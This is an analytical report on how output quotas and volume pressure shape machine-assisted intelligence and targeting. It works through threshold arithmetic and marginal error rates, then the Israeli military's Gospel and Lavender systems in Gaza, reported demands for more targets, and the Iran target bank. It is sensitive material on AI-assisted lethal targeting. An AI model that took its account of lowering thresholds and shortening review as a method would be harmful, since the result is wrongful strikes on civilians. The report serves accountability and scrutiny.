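# Output quotas and volume pressure in machine-assisted intelligence and targeting

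## How leads and targets are produced, scored and counted

Intelligence agencies, police forces and militaries use computers to pick out people, places and events for attention. The product may be a lead, which is a person, place or event that a system or analyst passes on for investigation. It may also be a name for a watchlist, or a target nomination, which is a formal proposal that someone in authority approve a person or object for attack. These outputs are easy to count, and some organizations have judged the work by how many leads it produces a month or how many targets a day. The worry is that when superiors want more names, staff can often supply them without learning anything new about the people concerned.

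Seven cases have left enough evidence to compare: Israeli targeting in Gaza, American targeting in the 2026 Iran war, US immigration enforcement, the policing platform in China's Xinjiang region, American phone surveillance and terrorism reporting after 2001, NATO's search for targets in Kosovo, and the counting of bodies and trucks in Vietnam. The path from raw data to action varies much less among these cases than the technology does.

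### From raw data to action

The process starts with collecting intercepted calls, phone locations, drone video, travel records and tips from the public. Whoever controls the sensors and the legal authority to use them determines which people can appear in the data.

A system then matches or scores the incoming records. Matching compares a record with an existing list, for example a traveler's name and birth date with a watchlist entry. Scoring gives each person or object a number based on how closely its data resemble those of known cases. Engineers and analysts influence the score by choosing the known cases and deciding how much each feature counts.

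A lead or target must then meet a threshold, either a score or a standard of evidence, to go forward. Anyone with access to the setting can change a score threshold in a minute, without new data. Lavender, the Israeli military's system for scoring people in Gaza, has an adjustable threshold of this kind. Where there are no scores, the threshold is a rule of evidence, such as requiring two independent sources, and a supervisor can relax it by memo or by routinely accepting less evidence.

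Review is the human check between a system's output and action on it. Supervisors control how thorough it is, mostly through staffing and deadlines. After review, an official or commander approves the case, someone carries out an interview, an arrest or a strike, and someone may assess the result.

The US military publishes a detailed account of its own process. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a manual for joint targeting, sets out six phases: the commander's objectives and guidance, target development, analysis of the available weapons and other capabilities, the commander's decision and assignment of forces, execution, and combat assessment. During target development, a possible target moves through a series of lists. Analysts open an electronic folder on it, and it becomes a candidate once the folder meets a set standard. A validation board or a similar body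 checks the candidate against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Component commands, such as the air component, then nominate validated targets for a given period, and the joint force commander approves one prioritized list.

The commander influences nearly every stage of this process. Validation applies the criteria in the commander's guidance, so broader guidance yields more valid targets from the same evidence. Vetting, in which intelligence agencies check whether a target is what the folder describes, is optional. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target because it would strain the agencies and take effort away from high-risk targets. If the agencies doubt a target, their assessment does not bind the commander. Targets that turn up during the current operating period, usually 24 hours, can also go through a faster process with much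 less coordination.

*Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) distinguishes systems that process intelligence, which leave the gravest decisions largely to human judgment, from systems that recommend or nominate targets, which let people offload the choice of whom to strike. Even when a person formally decides, the way a screen presents a recommendation can incline that person to accept it. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the policy institute IAPS, adds that the software has already narrowed the options before any human looks, and that a human short of time can hardly verify a recommendation independently. Both works base these points on how such systems operate, not on measured error rates, and how far people defer will vary with the unit and the workload.

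### Quotas, goals, pressure and published figures

A quota is a stated number of leads, targets or arrests that a unit must reach within a set period. It tends to leave a written record, such as an order or a performance plan.

A throughput goal sets how many leads or targets a unit should be able to handle per hour or day. A command that wants to be able to process 1,000 targets a day has not ordered anyone to find that many, but staff may interpret the goal that way because idle capacity is awkward to explain.

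Volume pressure, the broadest term, covers any demand from superiors for more output, whether or not they set a number. For example, a commander applies it by asking every morning why the list is so short. Evidence of informal pressure comes mainly from testimony, often anonymous, which makes it harder to confirm.

An organization may also publish a count without setting it as a goal. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence reports each year on the number of targets under Section 702, a legal provision for surveillance of foreigners abroad. According to Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases 13th annual IC transparency report*, the number rose in 2025, as it had in earlier years. The report exists to inform the public, and although the increase is evidence of more surveillance, it doesn't show that anyone had a quota to meet. A published figure becomes a goal when budgets,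 promotions or a superior's approval start to depend on it.

### What a lower threshold does

In an invented example, a system scores 100,000 people, of whom 2,000 belong to an armed group. At a strict threshold, it flags 1,200 members and 98 other people. Those 98 are false positives, people flagged by mistake, and they make up 7.6% of the list. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are correct, is 92.4%. Someone then lowers the threshold twice, while the unit's review time stays at 160 analyst hours.

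| Threshold | Members flagged | Others flagged | Total | Wrong, whole list | Wrong, names just added | Review time per name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1,200 | 98 | 1,298 | 7.6% | n/a | 7.4 min |
| Looser | 1,600 | 980 | 2,580 | 38% | 69% | 3.7 min |
| Loosest | 1,800 | 3,920 | 5,720 | 69% | 94% | 1.7 min |

The sixth column shows the marginal error rate, the share of mistakes among only the cases added when the threshold drops. Going from strict to looser adds 1,282 names, of whom 400 are members and 882 are not:

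marginal error rate = (980 − 98) / (2,580 − 1,298) = 882 / 1,282 ≈ 69%

Lowering the threshold further, to the loosest setting, adds 3,140 names, of which 2,940 (94%) are wrong. At each step, the error rate for the whole list is lower than the rate among the added names because the list also includes the more accurate earlier names. Anyone deciding whether to lower a threshold needs the error rate among the added names, since those are the only names the decision affects.

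Loosening the setting adds mostly non-members to the list. From strict to loosest, the list grows 4.4 times while the number of members on it grows by half. This is partly because non-members outnumber members by 49 to 1. At the looser setting the system wrongly flags only 1% of non-members, but 1% of 98,000 people is 980. The other reason is that a useful score ranks the likeliest members highest, so the strict list already includes most of the easy cases, and members are rarer among the people ranked below them.

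An accuracy figure therefore applies only to the threshold at which it was measured. An audit might accurately find that 92% of the names on the strict list are correct, but that figure would be badly misleading for the loosest list, where 31% are correct.

Review also suffers. The 160 hours allow 7.4 minutes a name on the strict list but only 1.7 on the loosest, where keeping the original pace would take about 705 hours. The reviewers' job is also harder, because one name in 13 used to be wrong and now more than two in three are. A reviewer who keeps rejecting names at the old rate will approve most of the errors.

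The looser settings flag 600 more members but also produce 3,822 more false positives. That might be tolerable if a flag only sends an analyst back to the file, but it is very hard to defend if a flag leads to a strike on a home.

Longer lists can also come from better intelligence. Suppose new data let the system find 1,800 members while still flagging only 98 non-members. The list would grow to 1,898 names, and the share of errors would fall to 5.2%. A superior who sees only the larger total cannot tell whether the intelligence improved or the threshold was lowered.

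### Why errors surface late

The software can count the names it produces immediately, without any outside facts. To learn how many are correct, someone has to check each case, or at least a random sample, against independent evidence. Members of the targeted group whom the system missed are even harder to count, because nobody has a reason to investigate them.

Military assessment mostly does not fill this gap, because it focuses on what happened to the chosen target. Under the procedure of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, an initial report within one or two hours of receiving information records a hit or a miss. A fuller report after four to six hours covers damage to the target's function, and a daily report covers the wider system to which the target belongs. Analysts also record collateral damage. A missile that destroys a wrongly identified house can still be recorded as a hit, and the physical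 damage will not reveal the mistake. Where there are no data, analysts usually leave the assessment blank or mark it unknown, though they may enter predicted damage as a placeholder.

People who find out they are on the terrorist watchlist can complain after the fact through an official process called redress, which GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, describes as a means to identify and correct errors in the list. Of 268 Americans on the list who sought redress in 2022 and 2023, the government removed roughly a third, according to figures from a federal oversight board reported by the law and policy site Just Security. This is not an error rate for the whole watchlist, because people who complain are an unusual group and some removals may reflect new information. Still, a third is a lot to find only after the people affected have objected. The board also found that 40% of people whom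 screeners first flag as potential matches turn out not to match. Those errors come from linking a traveler to the wrong record, and the record itself may be accurate.

A superior can see every day how many leads and targets were produced, but may never learn how accurate they were. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, an essay from the Canadian think tank CIGI, warns that the room for deliberation shrinks once operational success is associated with the speed and scale of targeting.

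### When a count becomes a goal

Two laws from the 1970s describe what tends to happen when officials steer by a number. The economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, noticed that the link between the money supply and national income broke down most sharply for whichever measure of money a central bank had chosen to steer by. Goodhart's law holds that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" under pressure "for control purposes", in the wording that Goodhart (2006) repeats. It dates from a 1975 conference in Sydney and appears in Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997), in *'Improving ratings'*, an article on the auditing of British universities. Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist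 Donald Campbell, goes further. The more officials use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. In one of Campbell's examples, police officers under pressure to solve a larger share of crimes could improve the figure by not recording a complaint until they had solved it.

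Applied to targeting, Goodhart's law implies that a longer list stops being a sign of better knowledge, and Campbell's law implies that the targeting itself gets worse. Neither is a law in the strict sense. Goodhart, in a note reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), calls his original remark a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation, and Campbell described the supporting evidence as mostly anecdotal. Economists have since developed a formal theory of incentives, but whether a particular count did damage remains a question of fact. Goodhart's note also makes a point directly relevant to intelligence work, that authorities that have set a target often want to show that they met it and may overlook manipulation by the people below them.

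Staff who need a higher count, and have no better intelligence, can get it in five ways:

1. **Lower the threshold.** The added names are worse than the average, as in the invented example.
2. **Widen the definition of who or what qualifies.** A list of commanders becomes a list of all members, or of people who associate with members. This can leave measured precision intact, because under the new rule the added people are correct entries.
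3. **Shorten review.** More names get through per hour, and reviewers with less time to find a reason for rejection will probably reject fewer.
4. **Reuse old entries.** Many militaries keep a target bank, a stored list of targets prepared in advance of a war or operation. Moving an entry from the bank to the day's list takes minutes. Checking that the building still has the same use takes longer.
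5. **Count results generously.** One compound becomes six targets, predicted damage becomes confirmed damage, or an arrest counts as a success whoever the person turns out to be.

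## How the Israeli military came to measure target production

In its earlier wars in Gaza, the Israeli air force ran out of prepared targets while the fighting was still going on. In *‘A mass assassination factory’*, which +972 Magazine published with the Hebrew-language site Local Call in November 2023, intelligence officers who served in those wars recalled that the air force attacked 100 to 200 targets a day. They said it had nothing of military value left to attack after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021. Noah Sylvia likewise writes in *Israel’s Targeting AI*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI, that the air force used to exhaust its known targets within a few weeks.

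The totals that +972 Magazine collected for each war give a sense of the pace.

| Operation | Days | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cast Lead, 2008–09 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| Pillar of Defense, 2012 | 8 | about 1,500 | 188 |
| Protective Edge, 2014 | 51 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 103 to 122 |
| Guardian of the Walls, 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| First five weeks of the 2023 war | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

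How soon a military runs out of targets depends partly on what it counts as a target, and adding a new category refills the list quickly. In the last four days of the 2014 war, the army bombed four tall buildings in Gaza and for the first time publicly defined a category called "power targets", which covers high-rises and public buildings. Officers who had worked on these targets told +972 that the main purpose of bombing them was to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. Israeli officials said at the time that they wanted to push Hamas toward a ceasefire, so the timing doesn't prove that planners were short of other targets.

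### The Targets Directorate and the Gospel

The army responded to the shortage by creating a permanent organization to find targets. Aviv Kochavi ordered its creation when he became chief of staff in 2019, and its targeting center opened that year. Israel National News, reporting on the opening, listed the aims of the new Targets Directorate as an efficient process and "increasing the rate of target acquisition" in all sectors, according to their importance. The center started with Gaza and was to use data science and machine learning. Tamir Hayman, then head of military intelligence, said at the opening that the center's job was also not to disappoint in quality.

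Raising the rate was therefore an official purpose from the beginning, although the announcement set no quota for staff. It was also reasonable, because a target bank that lasts ten days is a problem for a military that expects longer wars, and analysts who have to fill it during the fighting will have less time to check each entry than they would in peacetime.

The directorate's best-known tool is Habsora, or the Gospel in English. It proposes buildings and other sites to attack, whereas Lavender, the subject of the next section, scores people. The directorate combines drone footage, intercepted communications, open sources and data on the movements of individuals and groups. The Gospel reportedly uses this kind of data to recommend a location and estimate how many civilians a strike would kill. An analyst examines the recommendation and a commander approves or rejects it. According to RUSI,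 the army's stated goal is a "complete match" between the system's recommendation and the analyst's own, and military lawyers must sign off on every target, even when there are hundreds in a day.

The army has not publicly explained how the system weighs its data or what happens when the analyst and the system disagree. Sylvia doubts that it produces finished targets, because it would have to judge the reliability of many kinds of sources and merge them with existing records, and commanders would be unlikely to trust the result without human cross-checking. Sylvia thinks it more likely finds patterns and marks areas of interest, which people then use to create targets. +972 Magazine's sources describe more automation, including direct recommendations to attack the homes of suspected Hamas and Islamic Jihad members. Their account deserves more weight on this point because they worked in Israeli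 intelligence, while Sylvia argues from what militaries generally can do and will trust. In both accounts, the software speeds up production and a person can still stop a strike.

### What Kochavi's figures count

Kochavi presented the directorate's output as a success in two public statements. In the earlier one, a November 2022 speech reported in JNS's *IDF identifies ‘as many targets in a month as it did in a year’*, he said the military now needed "a month or two, depending on the arena" to identify as many targets as it used to identify in a year. That is a six- to twelvefold increase, though the headline gives only the one-month figure. The comparison covers targets the military identified, whether or not anyone attacked them.

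In 2023, after leaving the post, Kochavi said in an interview in Ynetnews' *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says* that the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the directorate generated 100 new ones a day during the 2021 war. Over a full year, that rate would produce 36,500 targets, or 730 times the old figure. An increase that large can't describe the same change as one of six to twelve times.

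The larger ratio compares quiet years with an eleven-day war. Targets are easier to find in a war, because fighters fire rockets, move between positions and talk on radios, and the military has more aircraft overhead to watch them. The 50 may also have been a low point, since in +972 Magazine's translation of the same interview, Kochavi says only that there were times when the army created 50 targets a year. The strike totals support this reading. At 50 a year, the army would have added fewer than 100 targets between the 2012 and 2014 wars, which were less than two years apart, yet it struck more than 5,000 in 2014. The rest must have come from earlier years, other units, discoveries during the fighting or repeat strikes.

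Kochavi added that the military attacked half of the new targets in 2021. If the directorate produced 100 a day for all eleven days, the military would have attacked 550 of them, a little over a third of the 1,500 targets struck in that war. Another 550 would have been left over, which is odd if the air force had run out of targets worth hitting. Perhaps too many civilians lived near the leftover sites, or the people and weapons there had moved. The officers who spoke to +972 may also have thought these targets had little value.

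Neither statement includes the number of correct targets, and it can't be worked out from the share that the military attacked. Kochavi cared about accuracy, and in the 2022 speech he praised strikes that destroyed munitions on one floor of a building without hurting noncombatants. But he offered the production figures as evidence for the technology, and he was trying to win an argument within the military. In the interview he recalled a senior general telling him that artificial intelligence doesn't win wars. Kochavi asked the general, "So, what were you saying?" after the 2021 operation.

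Kochavi said in the speech that the military had hardly needed to build new sensors, because it had connected its existing ones to artificial intelligence. The software could have lengthened the target lists by finding real targets in recordings that nobody had time to examine, or by accepting weaker evidence, and Kochavi's figures don't show which happened.

### Testimony from inside the directorate

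The most direct evidence that the count affected people's work comes from an anonymous source who worked in the directorate and spoke to +972 Magazine and Local Call. The source said that staff prepared targets automatically from a checklist and had no time to look into any of them deeply. The view in the unit was that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate".

The source describes volume pressure but mentions no daily number, deadline or penalty for falling short, so the testimony isn't evidence of a quota. The source also doesn't say who did the judging. If the source is truthful, at least some staff believed their superiors cared most about output, and such a belief can change how people work even without an order. The article leaves open whether the remark refers to the months before October 7, 2023, when Hamas attacked Israel, or to the war that followed.

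A former intelligence officer told the same reporters that the "emphasis is on quantity and not on quality", and that a person would look over each target before an attack but would not need to spend long on it. The two statements agree, but because the sources are anonymous, an outsider cannot know how independent the statements are. The army replied to the reporters that it follows international law and attacks only military targets. The published reply does not discuss how the army evaluated its intelligence staff.

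A security official who had worked on targets in previous operations told the investigation that the army had not regularly marked the homes of junior Hamas members in the past. The official said a strike on a home that was likely to kill five civilians was approved only if a senior commander lived there. In the new war, the official understood, staff could mark the home of any Hamas fighter, regardless of rank. Israel put Hamas's membership at about 30,000, so this change could add thousands of homes without lowering measured precision.

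Standards of evidence reportedly fell as well. One source said that once the war began, a senior intelligence officer told subordinates that the goal was to kill as many Hamas members as possible. According to the source, the army sometimes bombed using a phone location that covered a wide area, often to save the time needed to get a more precise one. The source described this shortcut as a result of the officer's pressure. The officer was pressing for more deaths, and a longer target list was a means to that end.

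Policy set from above also increased the supply of targets. Israel Hayom (2024), summarizing an investigation by The New York Times, reports that an order issued at 1 p.m. on October 7 gave mid-ranking officers more authority to strike, and that the military widened the range of targets and accepted more risk to civilians. Of the 2,687 targets that the army said it had bombed in the first five days, it classed 1,329, almost half, as power targets. It had struck nine power targets in the whole of the 2021 war. One former intelligence official told +972 that every building in Gaza has some connection to Hamas, so anyone who wants to turn a high-rise into a target can do so. Much of the growth in the count can therefore be explained without the Gospel or the way the directorate judged its staff.

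### Production and strikes in October and November 2023

In early November 2023, Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy* reported that the directorate was producing about 150 targets a day. At about the same time, The Times of Israel carried a military statement reporting 1,200 new targets since the ground offensive began the week before. If the offensive was then a week old, that is roughly 170 a day, which is consistent with the Ynetnews figure.

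The military was striking far more than this. By November 12, the war's 37th day, it said it had struck 15,000 targets in Gaza, according to Breaking Defense's *Israeli Air Force struck 31,000 targets in four months of war* (2024).

targets struck per day = 15,000 / 37 ≈ 405

new targets from the directorate = 150 × 37 = 5,550

targets from elsewhere = 15,000 − 5,550 = 9,450

Counting to November 10, as +972 Magazine does, gives the 429 a day in the table above.

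Most of the 9,450 probably have ordinary explanations. The directorate entered the war with a bank of several thousand targets. Strike cells at the military's Southern Command and troops on the ground found others. Breaking Defense reports that by February 20, 2024, aircraft had carried out 7,000 strikes in Gaza that forces in the field had called in, about 24% of the 29,000 targets hit there from the air. The same share of the first 15,000 would be about 3,600, which is likely too high because the ground offensive began only in the third week of the war. That estimate would leave 5,850 targets, which a bank of "several thousand" could just about supply. Repeat strikes may account for some of the rest. The military does not define "target", so a building it bombed twice might appear twice in the total.

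The gap therefore shows that the military was using up targets nearly three times as fast as the directorate could find new ones, though not that it invented targets or bombed without intelligence. Earlier in 2023, the officer in charge of the target bank had told The Jerusalem Post that the army could for the first time generate targets faster than it attacked them. At the rate of strikes in October, that was no longer true. The Jewish Press (2024) reports that the original database began to dwindle and that the military turned to its artificial intelligence system for hundreds of additional targets. Superiors would be most likely to press for more names, and staff most likely to accept weak ones, when the stock of targets was shrinking, but the totals cannot show that either happened.

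The later figures are consistent with a depleted target bank. Between November 12 and February 20, the total number of targets struck in Gaza rose by about 14,000, or 140 a day over 100 days, which is close to the directorate's reported output. The match could be a coincidence, because a ceasefire interrupted the bombing in late November, the ground war changed what the troops needed, and the November total may include targets hit by artillery, which the February total leaves out.

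The figure of 150 targets a day is uncertain. Ynetnews also wrote that the directorate had tripled its target list since the start of the war. At 150 a day, it would have added about 4,000 targets by early November, which would triple the list only if it had begun with about 2,000, a low number for "several thousand". The article's headline gives 12,000 as the number of targets identified, but its text gives 12,000 as the number struck. Whoever briefed the reporter probably gave a loose estimate of either the daily rate or the size of the list.

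The totals also can't confirm or refute the claim that analysts had no time to examine targets, so that claim depends on the testimony. The directorate has hundreds of people, and even 200 of them would average less than one new target each per day. But they also updated old entries and passed targets to troops under fire. In one case that Ynetnews describes, a jet was on its way with coordinates six minutes after a sensor detected an anti-tank squad. The war had also caught the directorate unprepared, because military intelligence had never simulated a full-scale war against Hamas.

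### Netanyahu's reported demand for 5,000 a day

Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu is the most senior person reported to have demanded a higher number. Nahum Barnea, a columnist for the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth and its website Ynet, reported the demand in March 2025. Anzalone (2025), in *Netanyahu Demanded the IDF Bomb Homes Without Intelligence*, summarizes the report in English for the site Antiwar.com. According to Barnea, the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, said at a meeting on October 9, 2023, that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) were bombing 1,500 targets a day. Netanyahu reportedly banged on the table and asked, "Why not 5,000?" When told that the military lacked the intelligence for so many, he replied that he was not interested in targets and that the military should take down houses.

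The account relies on unnamed sources describing a meeting seventeen months earlier. Anzalone's summary includes no response from Netanyahu or Halevi, and its subheading presents the question as a statement that the military "must strike 5,000 targets daily". Official records might eventually settle the matter. In October 2026, the broadcaster i24NEWS reported on about 1,000 documents that Netanyahu had given to Israel's State Comptroller, including transcripts of cabinet discussions and other conversations. Israel National News' *Secret transcripts expose Netanyahu's clashes with top brass* (2026) describes disputes recorded in these documents, but the main ones, such as the one over the invasion of Rafah, date from 2024 and later. The published conversations are also not necessarily word for word.

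The figure of 1,500 targets a day does not fit the military's own totals. Three days at that rate would be 4,500 targets, but the military counted only 2,687 in the first five days, an average of 537 a day. On October 16, the IDF (2023) reported "hundreds" of additional targets over the previous 24 hours in its daily recap. The count could have reached 1,500 on a single day if it was much lower on the others, but that can't have been the normal rate.

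Two mix-ups could have produced the number. At 537 targets a day, the military would have struck about 1,600 in the first three days, so Halevi may have given a running total that someone later remembered as a daily rate. Or he may have been talking about bombs, since the army said it dropped 6,000 in the first five days, which is 1,200 a day. Either mistake would make the details of the account less reliable without disproving that the exchange took place.

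The military's public statements at the time make the exchange plausible. On the day of the reported meeting, its chief spokesman, Daniel Hagari, said that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy", in +972 Magazine's translation. His remark is evidence of the general mood, but it doesn't show what Netanyahu said in private.

If Barnea's sources are right, the demand far exceeded what the directorate could supply. Its 150 new targets a day would have covered 3% of 5,000, and a bank of several thousand would have run out in about a day. The military never came close to that rate, and nothing in the account suggests that the number became an order. Netanyahu reportedly answered the objection by saying that he didn't need targets, which would mean he was asking for more bombing, with or without intelligence to justify it. Staff in the directorate would have felt such a demand only indirectly,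 if commanders who had to show a target for each strike then asked them for more.

### The target bank for Iran

Israel later used the same organization against Iran, in the twelve-day war of June 2025 and again in the campaign it began with the United States on February 28, 2026. Ynetnews' *This is how the IDF's 'target bank' was built for Iran*, published on March 8, 2026, reports that the number of possible targets had grown by "hundreds of percent" since the June war. Hundreds of intelligence staff worked in teams, each responsible for a type of target, such as commanders, missile stockpiles or institutions of the regime.

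Without a starting number, the percentage gives little idea of how long the list was. The military source who spoke to Ynetnews gave two reasons for the growth. Iran had moved headquarters, weapons and senior officials after the June war, so analysts had to find them again, and some old entries were presumably no longer valid. The military had also broadened its aims to include keeping the Iranian leadership from regaining control, so regime and internal security sites that had not interested it in June 2025 were now targets. As in Gaza, changing the definition of a target made the list longer, and here the military source openly said so.

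Before the war, Shlomi Binder, the head of military intelligence, visited American intelligence agencies and showed them the target bank, whose scope the source called unprecedented. This increased their confidence that Israel could carry out the strikes. A long list can also influence an ally that is deciding whether to join a war, even though the ally can check only some of the targets.

Israel kept producing targets during the fighting. By March 8, it had struck dozens that it had not defined beforehand, with the help of surveillance aircraft over Tehran. Israel National News quotes Binder telling intelligence staff to keep marking targets and saying that "we intend to add to the list every day". He had just mentioned the killing of more than 40 senior Iranians in 40 seconds, so the list was probably one of successful strikes on leaders. His remarks are encouragement from the top to produce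 more, but they include no number, and neither report includes testimony from staff about how superiors judged them.

Computers also helped after targets had been produced. A system called LOCHEM helped the air force prioritize Iranian targets and plan strikes on them, according to All Israel News' *AI boosted Israeli Air Force capabilities during Iran war*, which cites the head of the military unit responsible for the system.

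Israeli intelligence had monitored meetings of Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, and his closest advisers for much of the year before the February 28 strike that killed him, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported from interviews with Israeli officials. The group met almost every week, sometimes in different places. A count of targets would give a meeting that analysts had followed for months the same weight as a building they had identified the night before.

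## Lavender in Gaza: pressure for names and a lower threshold

The public first learned of Lavender, which rates people rather than buildings, from an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and worked with AI tools that produce human targets. They spoke anonymously, and Abraham refers to several of them by a letter. According to Fortune (2024), +972 also shared their accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's report relies on the same six people and isn't separate confirmation.

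### How Lavender rated people

In earlier wars, the army used the term "human target" for a senior commander whom it could kill at home even if civilians were nearby. Before such a strike, an officer had to gather evidence of the man's rank and find out where he lived and when he was there. After October 7, 2023, the army extended the term to every member of Hamas's military wing. Staff could do the checks by hand for a few dozen people, but not for the tens of thousands who now qualified. B., a senior officer, told Abraham that Israel had not routinely tracked the junior members before the war and did not know who they were.

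Lavender was supposed to find militants using surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Its developers trained it on people whom Israel already considered members of the military wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, so that it could identify features they shared and look for them in everyone else. It rated almost every resident from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant. The commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had listed examples of such features in a 2021 book on target machines, without naming Lavender. They included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses often. The last two probably mean much less during a war, when people who have fled their homes also move often and borrow phones.

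A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defense workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry in the training data. A system trained on these people will treat a civil servant's phone use as a sign of militancy and give higher ratings to others who use their phones the same way, including people who have never worked for Hamas.

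Someone has to decide how high a person's rating must be before that person is marked for attack. "Col. Yoav", who commanded Unit 8200's data science and AI center, described this step in a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University about a machine for detecting dangerous people. "We rank the results and determine the threshold", he said, and stressed that people make the final decisions.

Four of the officers said Lavender had marked some 37,000 Palestinians, most of them junior. B. called this the peak and said the number changed all the time, depending on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". Under a broader definition, police officers and civil defense workers began to appear on the list. Nobody has published how many of the 37,000 the army bombed. In principle, a list of that size could consist entirely of militants, since Israel put Hamas's membership at about 30,000 early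 in the war and a military database from 2025 lists 47,653 active members of the two groups.

### Who wanted more names and who supplied them

B. told Abraham, "We were constantly being pressured: 'Bring us more targets.' They really shouted at us." On a day when too few people had a high enough rating, "we attacked at a lower threshold". He said the unit had finished its targets very quickly.

In this account, someone got more names by changing a setting, with no new intelligence about the people concerned. The account comes from one man, B., who mentions no number that the unit had to reach, so the pressure he describes was informal. He doesn't say who did the shouting. The air force came at 5 a.m., he says, and bombed all the houses his unit had marked, so a short list may have left aircraft without targets. He also recalled frustration around him that the army was not attacking enough.

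Another officer added people to the tracking system without being pressured to. The army put marked people into tracking software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", which alerted a targeting officer when they entered their family homes. "One day, totally of my own accord", this officer said, he added about 1,200 people because the number of attacks had decreased. It made sense to him at the time, but "in retrospect, it seems like a serious decision". He left Lavender's threshold unchanged but exposed more people to attack by putting them under surveillance. Staff usually copied such names from existing lists. The addition was large for one officer, given that the whole military struck an average of 537 targets a day in the first five days of the war.

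The officers attribute the main choices to different levels of the army.

| Choice | Who made it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a human target | The army, as general policy | After October 7 |
| Allow up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths per junior member | The army, as general policy | First weeks of the war, with changes |
| Adopt Lavender's names without checking the evidence behind them | The army, after a sample check | About two weeks into the war |
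| Demand more targets | People B. does not identify, presumably superiors | "Constantly" |
| Attack at a lower rating | "We", apparently B.'s unit | On days short of targets |
| Add about 1,200 people to home tracking | One officer, acting alone | When attacks declined |

The army's general policies determined who could be a target and how much harm to civilians was acceptable. Within those limits, fairly junior people could add hundreds of names in a day. The officer who added the 1,200 said that such decisions "were not made at high levels". A senior commander's complaints about short lists could therefore have led someone to lower the threshold without the commander hearing about it.

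The officers disagree about how long the shortage of targets lasted. B. remembered days without targets, but C., who used several of the automated programs, said that "the targets never end" and that another 36,000 were always waiting. Both could be right if B. was describing the period before the army adopted the whole list, or days when few of the highest-rated people were at home. The accounts conflict more over timing. E. said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and then stopped, mainly to save bombs in case of a war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. Others said the army approved automatic use of the list only about two weeks into the war, and began tracking everyone on it a few weeks later. The officers may have served in units with different rules. In any case, demand for names was not equally strong throughout, and a shortage of bombs could outweigh it.

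### The 90% sample

Lavender was at first only an auxiliary tool. Before letting officers adopt its names automatically, the army had intelligence staff check a random sample of several hundred by hand. They found that it had correctly identified a person's affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. B. defended the result. "It has proven itself", he said, adding that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

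The sample was big enough. If it had 300 names, the margin of error from chance alone would be:

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300) ≈ 3.4 percentage points

A careful check of 300 names would thus put the true figure somewhere between about 87% and 93%, at the setting in use that day. B. said that the setting later moved. An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the army drew its sample from a list of 20,000 names, of which 2,000 were wrong, and then lowered the threshold until the list reached 37,000. If 40% of the 17,000 added names were wrong, the share of errors on the whole list would be:

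(2,000 + 0.4 × 17,000) / 37,000 = 8,800 / 37,000 ≈ 24%

The marginal error rate in this example is 40%, four times the rate in the sample. The true marginal rate is unknown, but it was very likely above 10%, since a useful rating puts the people most likely to be militants at the top of the list.

Small changes also matter because the system rated so many people. If 90% of the 37,000 names were correct, 3,700 were wrong. If the 47,653 members in the later database were the true total, those 3,700 people would be about one in 600 of Gaza's other residents. If Lavender had wrongly marked one in 100 instead, the errors would have numbered about 22,500. Small children and most women were easy to rule out, so the errors would have fallen mainly on men and teenage boys.

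It is also unclear what staff counted as correct in the 90% figure. Abraham describes the sample as a test of affiliation with Hamas, but elsewhere describes the other 10% as people who were not in its military wing. A police officer on Hamas's payroll would count as correct under the first description but as an error under the second. If staff checked only for affiliation, they could have counted civilians on the list as correct.

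Even a correct name could lead to a strike on the wrong man, because the army located people through their phones. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target had given his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man, and the army then bombed that man at home with his family. Checking whether a sample of the named people belonged to Hamas would not reveal these mistakes. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the military uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations.

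In Abraham's account, the army approved Lavender for automatic use after checking a single sample. It could have drawn a new sample each time the threshold moved, which would have taken a few hundred manual checks.

### Twenty seconds per name

After the approval, B. said, he spent about 20 seconds on each junior target and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". That was just long enough to hear whether the voice on the phone was male. The military wings have no women, so a woman's voice meant Lavender had probably made a mistake. This check would catch a phone that had passed to a man's wife, but not one that had passed to his brother.

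Workload alone doesn't explain such a short check. B. handled dozens of targets a day. Checking fifty takes about 17 minutes at 20 seconds each, and a little over four hours at five minutes each. B. surely had other duties, but the army required no more than the voice check, and he said the purpose was to save time and produce targets without hindrance. Another officer defended the policy, arguing that a senior commander was worth the staff time, but that for a junior militant the army should accept the machine's margin of error and the deaths that came with it. This argument depends on knowing the margin of error, but the army had measured it before the threshold changed.

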